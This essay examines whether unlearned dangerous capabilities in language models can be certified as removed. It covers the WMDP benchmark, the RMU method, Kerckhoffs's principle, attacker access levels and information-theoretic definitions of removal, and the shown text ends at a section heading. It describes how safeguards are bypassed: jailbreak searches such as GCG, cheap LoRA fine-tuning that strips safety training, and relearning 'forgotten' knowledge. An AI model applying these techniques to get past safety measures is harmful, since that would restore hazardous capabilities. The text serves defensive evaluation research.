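# Should Unlearned AI Capabilities Be Certified Against Attackers Who Hold the Model's Weights?

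## Unlearning and the claim that a capability has been removed

Machine unlearning is a family of methods that change a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Most research has aimed to delete personal data from models. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed unlearning to remove dangerous capabilities from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Typical targets are knowledge of how to make a pathogen or break into a computer network. If the method works, a developer can state that the model no longer has the capability. Whether that statement is true depends heavily on who looks for the capability and what access they have to the model.

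### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A network that predicts the next word of microbiology papers well has learned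 a good deal of microbiology. As *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) stresses, that knowledge is spread and entangled across the weights, so a developer can't remove it by deleting it from one place.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which becomes expensive for big models. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a less expensive method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all, two matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold only 65,536 numbers, and their product has the right shape to add to the original weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the technique cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000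 and the memory needed to a third. Changing how a large model behaves therefore costs far less than building one.

Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Some hosts also sell fine-tuning through the API, but they keep the weights. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

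### From refusal to unlearning

The usual defence against misuse is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline dangerous requests, for instance by rewarding refusals and penalising harmful answers. This changes how the model responds to such requests but leaves what it learned in pretraining largely intact, and people have found many ways to elicit that knowledge.

One way is the jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers anyway. Developers have become better at blocking jailbreaks, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Another way is to train the refusals out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several demonstrations. In one, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training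 of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. In another, Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a hosted model through its fine-tuning API.

Unlearning was meant to remove hazardous knowledge so that even a jailbroken model could not reveal it. The Center for AI Safety's announcement *The WMDP Benchmark* contrasts existing safeguards, which train a model to suppress or refuse, with unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". The cleanest method would be to discard the hazardous texts and pretrain from scratch, but few developers could afford to do that for every removal. Unlearning methods instead try to approximate the result by editing the existing model. The developer supplies a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep, then adjusts the weights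 so that the model does badly on the first and well on the second.

The privacy research that gave unlearning its name had an easier target. A person who invokes the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, wants particular records deleted, and the developer can in principle list them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most viable application of unlearning for that reason, though the law treats deletion as yes-or-no while the available tests give only probabilities. Copyright complaints are easier still to meet, because they are usually about a model reproducing a text word for word, and Shankar and colleagues judge that suppressing the output is enough in standard conditions.

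A dangerous capability can't be traced to any such list of records. The danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help, and a model can sometimes reach the same result from other material. Barez and colleagues give the example of a chemical synthesis route. After a developer removes it, the model may rebuild it by combining the harmless chemistry it still has, which legitimate users need. Deleting every document about the route would satisfy a privacy regulator but might not remove the danger.

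### The WMDP benchmark

Anyone who claims to have removed a capability needs a way to measure it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided both a public test and an unlearning method. The Center for AI Safety's announcement was about the first version of this work. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average.

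The questions are called a "proxy" because the experts who wrote them did not want to publish instructions for making weapons. They wrote about knowledge that borders on the dangerous material or forms part of it, and removed any questions they considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private set, to check later whether the public questions were a fair substitute.

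The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Because no written response is involved, even a model trained to refuse cannot do so, which makes a low score look like a lack of knowledge rather than a refusal.

### RMU, step by step

The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the numbers a layer of the network produces for each token.

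The developer begins with two identical copies of the model, freezing one as a reference and modifying the other. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used the research papers that the question writers had drawn on as the forget set. The set excluded the questions themselves because the aim was to unlearn a whole field from a sample. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. The developer then picks a layer (the seventh for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model) and draws a random vector **u** of length one, which then stays fixed.

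Training lowers the sum of two quantities. The forget loss takes hazardous passages, runs them through the changing copy, and measures how far the activations at the chosen layer lie from *c***u**, the random vector stretched by a factor *c*. The retain loss takes ordinary passages, runs them through both copies, and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are. Averaged over tokens, the whole objective is

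$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where *M*(*x*) stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The first term drags hazardous text towards an arbitrary point. The second holds everything else still, and the weight α sets how much that counts. At the outset the copies are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss has any pull. Once the weights begin to move, activations on ordinary text drift too, and a large α makes even a small drift expensive. Li and colleagues found their values by trial: α = 1,200 and *c* = 6.5 for Zephyr-7B, but α = 350 and *c* = 300 for the larger Yi-34B. The job takes a few hundred batches of text and alters only three layers, the chosen one and the two before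 it.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why this makes a model fail at virology questions. If training succeeds, every token of a hazardous passage reaches the later layers as roughly the same vector, *c***u**, whatever the passage was about. Those layers can barely distinguish one question from another, so the scores they give to possible next words become partly random and the model produces wrong or nonsensical text.

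This procedure stops hazardous text from reaching the later layers in a usable form, but it leaves those layers unchanged and does not find and erase the weights that encode facts about pathogens. Li and colleagues conceded that because RMU changes only three layers, it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Why a fall to chance passed for removal

RMU succeeded on the benchmark, where earlier methods had failed. The table shows the percentages of correct answers that Li and colleagues report before and after unlearning. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

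| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These models are old and small by present standards, but the pattern was striking in 2024. The three rival methods tried on Zephyr-7B either left much of the hazardous knowledge in place or severely damaged the model's general abilities. RMU also weakened the model in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%.

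A model that scores near chance seems to have lost the tested knowledge, and Li and colleagues found further support for this. Scores on the 122 private questions fell similarly to those on the public ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the right answer off the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance at any layer. The team also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that jailbreaks a model when added to a prompt. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but yielded gibberish against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

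The evidence is weaker than it looks. "Near random" is a little generous, because someone guessing blindly at 1,273 questions would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% nineteen times in twenty. Guessing alone is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 31.2%, though clues in the wording of the options may account for part of the difference. The jailbreak test used only one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, and Huu-Tien and colleagues have an explanation for its result that does not require the knowledge to be gone. GCG decides which characters to try by calculating how a small change in the prompt would alter the output. When every hazardous prompt leads to the same *c***u**, that calculation returns almost nothing, so GCG has little to guide its search. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and concluded that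 multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it does not measure what the model writes when it answers freely.

Li and colleagues specified an attacker with API access, who receives the model's output tokens and the scores behind them but never sees the activations. They excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, meaning their account of what the attacker knows and can do. They reasoned that the provider of a hosted model can always apply unlearning as the last step before serving it, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. This argument is sound for hosted models, but it does not apply once the weights are public, because the attacker can then fine-tune the model after the provider's unlearning. In an appendix, they report that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance.

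The word "altogether" in the announcement went well beyond this, because it turned a result about people who send prompts into a claim about what the model contains.

### What a certificate would decide

The difference matters most when someone has to act on the claim. In a certificate of removal, the developer or an outside evaluator would state that a model lacks a named capability against a named attacker. For a hosted model, the certificate could support a decision to open the service to the public. Li and colleagues suggested such an arrangement, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model and vetted biologists and security researchers get the full one.

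For an open-weight model, the certificate would inform the decision whether to publish at all. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort such decisions into zones. A green-zone model may be released in full, a yellow-zone model gets a staged or restricted release, and a red-zone model's release stops. They cite GLM-5.3, whose developer first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations.

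A credible certificate could move a model from yellow to green. But Tse and colleagues reserve green for models whose remaining risk is acceptable both as released and after others have modified them, including by malicious fine-tuning. A score from prompting the unmodified model covers only the risk as released.

When certifiers attest that a capability has been removed, should they assume an attacker who can only send prompts, or one who holds the weights and can change them? If they must assume the latter, what can they truthfully claim?

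## Kerckhoffs's principle and the three kinds of attacker access

Military cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a key, which its users can replace. Researchers in machine-learning security have adopted the principle. Applied to unlearning, it means a certifier should assume that attackers know the unlearning method. It does not settle whether attackers can read the model's weights or rewrite them, so it is not a reason to certify every unlearned model against attackers who hold the weights.

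### The requirement of 1883

In January 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, asked what an army should want from a cipher. He set aside the ciphers that a few people might improvise for a short exchange of letters. He was interested in a system that would serve all of an army's commanders for an unlimited time. Such commanders can't revise their arrangements whenever they please, and they shouldn't carry anything that would help an enemy read a captured dispatch. He listed six requirements:

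1. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not need secrecy, and it must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

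Kerckhoffs reported that everyone accepted the last three requirements but that the others were in dispute. The second is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, *il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret* ("it must not require secrecy"). He was referring to the material part of the system, meaning the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices that people need to apply it, rather than to the key. An army can tolerate losing those if all it still has to hide is a key that is short enough to memorise and easy to change.

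Kerckhoffs mainly objected to the code dictionary that the French army then used. Too many people needed a copy, and even if every clerk was honest, the enemy might capture one in any battle. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Lerida and Mequinenza. Kerckhoffs even rejected an improved grille cipher by the Austrian colonel Fleissner, which he thought unbreakable, because it depended on secrecy. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

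Kerckhoffs wrote that the freedom to change keys was essential but a deceptive advantage, because commanders could not count on changing them amid the upheavals of a long campaign. Some of his contemporaries thought a cipher only needed to hold for three or four hours, since most orders are out of date by then. Kerckhoffs replied that some secrets matter for longer, and that an enemy who has solved one dispatch can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. His reply applies even more strongly to unlearning, because instructions for making a pathogen stay useful for much longer than most military orders.

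### Shannon's version

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), put the same assumption into mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁, T₂ and so on, with a probability for each. The key *i* picks one of them. The sender turns the message *M* into the cryptogram *E*, and the receiver, who also has the key, reverses the step:

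$$E = T_i M, \qquad M = T_i^{-1} E$$

A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, is a family of 26! possible substitutions, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities. The only thing the enemy doesn't know is which member of the family the sender picked.

He expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know what kind of cipher they are facing. He replied that his definition can cover this ignorance. If the enemy is unsure whether a message uses substitution or transposition, the choice between them counts as part of the key. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because anyone who uses a system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

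One consequence of this definition that matters for unlearning is that a system with only one possible transformation "has no secrecy", as Shannon put it, because an enemy who knows the system can apply the inverse. The enemy then has the same information as the intended reader. All the secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen.

### Does hiding the method help?

A designer could follow the principle and still keep the method secret as an extra precaution. The case against depending on that secrecy is partly that methods can leak, as with the code dictionary, and partly that they are hard to replace afterwards. An army can change a memorised key by telling people the new one, but to replace a dictionary it must compile and print a new one and deliver copies to everybody.

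Hidden designs also tend to go untested. Kerckhoffs tells of an enciphered dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer solved it within hours. Kerckhoffs blamed misplaced confidence in such ciphers partly on the lack of any serious work on codebreaking.

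Security researchers have used "security by obscurity" as a term of abuse for decades, though they argued mostly from experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026) adds a game-theoretic argument. In its simplest model, two hackers choose between two systems that differ only in that examining the open one is free and examining the closed one costs *k*. Each hacker is either good, and reports flaws so that the owner can fix them, or bad, and exploits or sells them. A bad hacker earns more from a find than a good one does, so *V*_B > *V*_G. The first hacker to find a flaw in a system wins that system, and the odds of being first depend on skill.

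A hacker pays the entry cost *k* to examine the closed system only if the resulting increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the reward, is at least *k*. The same increase is worth more to a bad hacker, so the entry cost deters good hackers first. Whoever finds a flaw in the closed system is therefore more likely to be bad than whoever finds one in the open system.

This holds whenever *V*_B is at least 2*k*. If both hackers always chose the open system, a bad hacker of the lowest skill would have less than an even chance of winning there, and so would expect less than *V*_B/2. By switching, that hacker would have the closed system alone and gain *V*_B − *k*, which is at least *V*_B/2, so the hacker would switch. If *V*_B is below 2*k*, both hackers may ignore the closed system, and then obscurity works.

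Park and Park extend the result to many hackers and many systems. If there are enough hackers, and very strong motivation is more common among the bad ones, closed systems are more likely to have a flaw first found by a bad hacker, even counting the cases where nobody finds one. The number of hackers need not be huge, because if five on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1%. Their model assumes that at least some good hackers can inspect open systems for free. It also covers only one argument against obscurity, that open scrutiny gets flaws found and fixed. That argument applies to an AI model on the developer's own servers, but it is much weaker for downloaded weights, which the developer can't patch.

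Other authors defend a limited role for obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding how a system works, on top of the best available protections, may well make an attacker's job harder, since the attacker must first work out what they are facing. They object to obscurity as the main protection. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, goes further. He points out that modern cryptography already accepts that attackers have limited computing power, yet still treats them as perfect programmers who will discover any attack that exists. Because real attackers also have limited ingenuity, he proposes that a system could gain some security from being hard to figure out.

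Pavlovic's observation about attackers is fair, but he offered a research direction, not a working method. The margin he hoped to exploit is also shrinking because, as Park and Park note, AI tools have made the search for flaws far more efficient and opened it to more people. Obscurity is mostly unavailable for unlearning anyway, because researchers publish their methods. For RMU, the method described in the previous section, anyone can look up the loss function, the layers it changes and the settings its inventors used.

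### The principle in machine-learning security

Machine-learning researchers took up the principle while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A typical example is a photograph altered too slightly to change what it shows, but enough that an image classifier mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against such inputs, says that every defence should come with a threat model stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment could show that the defence fails to do what it promises. The guide follows Kerckhoffs in saying that testers should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, even if the attacker can't see the model's weights.

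They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace, so that a leak does no lasting harm, and if people who query the system cannot extract any information about it. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

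The guide was a response to the failure of most defences proposed for image classifiers, which were broken soon after publication because their tests had been wrong or incomplete. One common mistake was to run existing attacks with their default settings. Those attacks had been tuned against older defences, so their failure against a new one was weak evidence that it worked. Carlini and colleagues insist instead on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

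Gradient masking shows the difference. Many attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of the input would alter the model's output. Some defences distorted the gradient, so the standard attacks failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Attackers who knew about the defence got round it by sending many inputs and learning from the returned labels, or by taking the gradient of a different quantity.

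The jailbreak test on RMU may have the same weakness. Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that RMU leaves GCG, an automated prompt search, with almost no gradient to follow. An adaptive tester would start from that explanation and try a search that needs no gradient at that layer, or one that first looks for wordings that RMU fails to scramble.

### Method, weights and the power to change them

Carlini and colleagues define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. For unlearning, it helps to separate three kinds of access that people tend to group under that term: knowing how the developer carried out the unlearning, reading the weights, and changing them.

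Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that every attacker knows the method, including one who can only type prompts. A certifier of a hosted model should therefore tell the testers which unlearning method the developer used, which layers it changed and what sort of text went into the forget set. These details could help an attacker even without the weights. For example, someone who knows that RMU reacts to text resembling microbiology papers has a reason to phrase the question in words a microbiologist wouldn't use.

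The principle allows the defender to keep one secret, which could be the weights, so it does not establish that an attacker can read them. Attackers can read the weights if the developer publishes them. Otherwise, the certifier needs evidence about how well the developer guards them and who might want to steal them.

The older fields rarely considered attackers who rewrite the system. An enemy who rewires a captured cipher machine gains nothing from the rewiring, because the dispatches still come from unaltered machines. Similarly, a criminal who wants to get a malicious file past a company's malware detector has to fool the detector that the company runs, so retraining a private copy to call the file harmless would not help. Carlini and colleagues accordingly place tampering with a network's weights outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples.

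Someone who attacks an unlearned model wants answers for their own use, so an altered copy that gives those answers is as good as the original. Machine-learning security usually assumes a white-box attacker who can read everything about the model but doesn't change it. That attacker is weaker than an ordinary person who has downloaded the model and can also alter it.

A developer can also grant the ability to read a model separately from the ability to change it. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model through its API changes the weights without seeing them. An auditor on the developer's premises might be allowed to inspect activations but not to train anything. But anyone who holds a copy of the weights can both read and change them.

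### Looking for the key

Kerckhoffs's principle lets a defender rely on a key, which raises the question of what an unlearned model's key would be. A key separates authorized users from everyone else, and it should meet Carlini and colleagues' two conditions.

**The weights** of a hosted model make a poor key, although they are the obvious candidate because the developer keeps them secret. Changing a key protects an army's future messages, but putting new weights on a server doesn't disable a stolen copy, which still contains whatever hazardous knowledge it had. The weights also fail a strict reading of the second condition, since every answer a model gives reveals a little information about them. A certifier might still decide to count well-guarded weights as a secret, but not once they are public.

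**The forget set** is useful to an attacker, who can retrain the model on it. The developer can't replace it after a leak, because the facts about a virus, for example, stay the same. Its contents are also not hard to guess, because an unlearned model fails at questions about the subject it was made to forget.

The developer must hide **the original checkpoint**, the model before unlearning, but it corresponds to the message rather than the key. Anyone who has it can ignore the unlearned version. If vetted biologists get the full model, as Li and colleagues suggested, the biologist's password is a real key. The developer can replace it within minutes, and nobody can work it out by chatting with the public model. But the password is part of the login system, not of unlearning.

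RMU also uses a vector, **u**, and pushes the model's activations on hazardous passages towards *c***u**. Anyone who can read activations can therefore recover **u** by running a few such passages and averaging. It closely resembles the fixed vector that Carlini and colleagues use as an example of a bad secret, although it might look like a key because the developer draws it at random.

The remaining possibility is that nothing plays the part of the key. If the weights still hold the capability and unlearning has only blocked access to it, the model is like Shannon's system with a single transformation. An attacker with the weights has all the information there is about undoing the block, and only has to do the work. If unlearning has destroyed the information, it can't be reversed, so the model is not a secrecy system in Shannon's sense, which requires reversible transformations. In both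 cases secrecy does nothing against an attacker who holds the weights. Protection has to come from information missing from the weights, or from the amount of work needed to recover the capability.

### Access levels as games

The access levels are easier to compare if we treat them as versions of one game between an evaluator and an attacker. The evaluator names a capability and writes test questions about it, which stay private so that the attacker can't train on the answers. The evaluator then tells the attacker how the developer made the model unlearn the capability, and sets an attack budget *B* of data, computing power, time and skill. The attacker uses the budget for whatever the access level permits. The evaluator then asks the attacker the questions and records the share answered correctly with the model's help.

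| Access level | What the attacker has | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An interface that returns outputs | Send any prompts, choosing each in the light of earlier answers |
| White-box, no changes | The above, plus a view of weights and activations | Also use gradients to search for prompts, and read answers off the activations |
| White-box with changes | The above, plus a copy to alter | Also fine-tune, prune, compress or edit the model |

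Write 𝒜_L(*B*) for the set of all attacks that level *L* permits within the budget. The attacker's success at that level is the expected score of the best attack in the set:

$$V_L(B) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_L(B)} \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(a)]$$

An attacker with more access can always decline to use it, so each set contains the one for the level above it in the table. With the same budget, it follows that

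$$V_{\text{black-box}}(B) \le V_{\text{no changes}}(B) \le V_{\text{with changes}}(B)$$

A low value at the bottom level therefore guarantees low values at every level, but a low black-box value guarantees nothing about the others. The gap can be very large. In *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately crude filter for TOFU, a test in which a model has to forget certain fictional authors. The filter searches the question and the answer for those authors' names and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about them and left every other answer intact. Judged by its answers to these questions, the filtered system has forgotten the authors nearly perfectly, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

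A certificate of removal promises that *V*_L(*B*) is below some threshold. Testing can't establish this directly. An evaluator who tries *n* attacks gets *n* scores, and since those attacks are only some of the permitted ones, the results show only that

$$\max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n) \le V_L(B)$$

apart from sampling error. The best score so far is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, whereas the certificate needs an upper bound. One successful attack is enough to refute it, but no number of failed ones can prove it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason, and note that the exact maximum is usually too hard to compute. Trying attacks at random doesn't help much. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an adversary who searches on purpose may go straight to it.

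Simple changes to a test can change the bound a lot. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models unlearn facts about famous people and then asked for the same kind of knowledge in different formats. One method, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple choice. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have thought the method worked much better than it did.

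The budget matters as much as the choice of attack. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) used their own method to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on part of the forget set. They scored its answers to questions about the books from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answers. The original model scored 46 and the unlearned one 0. After 50 steps of fine-tuning the score was still only 0.3, and an evaluator whose budget ran out there would have reported that the knowledge stayed gone. The score rose to 17 after 75 steps and 33 after 100.

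To get an upper bound, an evaluator would have to try every permitted attack or prove mathematically that none works. Such proofs exist for simpler models, but Thaker and colleagues judge that they mostly don't apply to large language models, which are too big and too slow to retrain. For now, how far a low score can be trusted depends on how much effort and ingenuity evaluators put into trying to raise it.

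### What unlearning papers assume

Most unlearning papers do not say which of these games they are playing, according to Thaker and colleagues. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 in an online collection of work on the subject and found that 82% evaluated their methods by putting forget and retain questions to the model. A paper with no other evidence has in effect tested a black-box attacker, and one who isn't trying very hard. The papers that do state their assumptions differ widely:

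| Paper | What the attacker has | May the attacker change the weights? | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Output tokens and the scores behind them | No | No view of the activations |
| Thaker and colleagues | Answers to questions | No | Ordinary questions on the benchmark's own topic |
| Ye and colleagues | Answers to questions | No | Plain language in any format, with no automated prompt search |
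| Yan and colleagues, jailbreak test | Text from a hosted API | No | A bounded number of queries |
| Yan and colleagues, relearning test | The unlearned weights and part of the forget set | Yes | At most 400 samples and 150 training steps, with no earlier checkpoints |

Yan and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who fine-tunes the model, while Carlini and colleagues use it for one who does not change the weights, so "white-box robustness" could mean quite different things in two papers. Yan and colleagues defend their limits by arguing that a method that fails against a modest attacker is unlikely to survive a stronger one. This is a good reason to trust the failures they report, but not the successes.

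Thaker and colleagues tested unlearning methods against the weakest attacker they considered reasonable, and several still failed. In one experiment they joined two TOFU questions, one about an author the model was supposed to forget and one about an author it was supposed to remember. One method, which trains a classifier to spot forbidden questions, missed the combined question, and the model answered both parts correctly. With another method, the model refused to answer either part. A curious user might easily cause both kinds of failure by asking about two authors at once.

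They recommend that every unlearning paper state its threat model, including four details. It should specify what kinds of question the attacker may ask, from ordinary ones to arbitrary strings of characters, and whether the attacker can download the weights and fine-tune them. It should also specify what the API returns and how often the attacker may call it, and whether the attacker can get earlier checkpoints, which would allow a comparison of the model before and after unlearning. Without this information, readers can't tell when a method should work or compare two methods fairly. When papers leave it out, some researchers run every known attack on every method, which penalises a method for failing at something its designers never promised.

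Researchers can state a threat model clearly but choose it because it suits their defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. Thaker and colleagues urge authors to consider which restrictions on attackers are realistic, and suggest that limiting access to the weights may be more realistic than limiting what people ask. By that standard, a certificate for a hosted model might reasonably exclude attackers who hold the weights, but excluding unusual prompts would be hard to justify.

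## What "removed" can mean: hidden, absent or costly to regain

A certificate of removal has to specify the attacker and define "removed". Barez and colleagues write that after unlearning a system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge in question. Those are two different requirements, because a model can retain knowledge it never exhibits. In privacy research, a model has unlearned some data if it could just as well have come from training without that data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead sets the standard that restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

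### Four conditions

Here θ denotes the trained model's weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, so *U*(θ) denotes the weights after unlearning. Each meaning of "removed" can then be stated as a condition that a model meets or fails.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | On a stated set of prompts, the model scores no higher than a stated threshold |
| Information | The weights *U*(θ) carry no information about the answers the model should have lost |
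| Retraining | Unlearning produces any given kind of model about as often as training without the forget set would |
| Cost | Every attack that lifts the score above the threshold costs at least a stated amount |

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Refusal training can satisfy the behaviour condition while leaving all the knowledge in place. If two textbooks cover the same material and the developer retrains without one of them, the new model meets the retraining condition but can still answer questions about that material. A model with no trace of the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded can learn it from a single sentence, so meeting the information condition does not make knowledge hard to regain.

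*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that "unlearning" should refer only to the retraining condition. It classifies the WMDP benchmark as a test of capability suppression, and RMU as obfuscation. It accepts both aims, but objects that papers promise one guarantee and test for another, so that a blanket refusal can earn an excellent score. A certificate can avoid this confusion by stating the condition it relies on.

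### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the information condition an exact form. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question. Unlearning fully removes the information about that answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another:

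$$I(U(\theta);Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights. *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ)) is the average uncertainty left after someone has extracted all the information about it in the weights.

Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the WHO was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. Suppose both years had been equally likely, and every source in the training data reported whichever one occurred. Before reading the weights, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the year. If the weights record the year, reading them removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the weights and the year is one bit. If unlearning has worked, the weights would have been the same whichever year occurred, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Reading them then leaves the observer as unsure as before, so the mutual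 information is zero.

The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. Rough knowledge of what the WHO is would be enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, and Deeb and Roger don't want to count that as a leak. The restriction is sensible for dates, but it excludes anything a model can infer from knowledge that unlearning wasn't meant to remove, such as the chemical synthesis route that worried Barez and colleagues.

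### From accuracy to bits

An attacker's accuracy puts a floor under the mutual information. Take two-way questions whose answers are evenly balanced, and suppose that an attacker who holds the weights gets 83% of them right. Call the attacker's guess *Ŷ*. Because the attacker computes the guess from the weights, it can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do:

$$I(U(\theta);Y) \ge I(\hat{Y};Y)$$

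Anyone who sees the guess is unsure only about whether it is wrong, which happens with probability 0.17. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no event of probability *p* is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and *h*(0.17) is about 0.66 bit. This is the two-way case of a result known as Fano's inequality, and it gives

$$I(U(\theta);Y) \ge 1 - h(0.17) \approx 0.34 \text{ bit}$$

So the weights retain at least about a third of the original bit per question, and may well retain more. A model that always answered 66% of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would also score 83%, but it would retain 0.66 bit per question on average. A model could even retain the whole bit in a form that this attack recovers poorly.

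Near 50% accuracy, the floor is almost useless. An accuracy of 52% guarantees only about a thousandth of a bit, and 50% guarantees nothing. High accuracy after an attack therefore proves that information survived, but low accuracy could mean either that the information is gone or that the attack was poor.

### Retraining on some facts to uncover others

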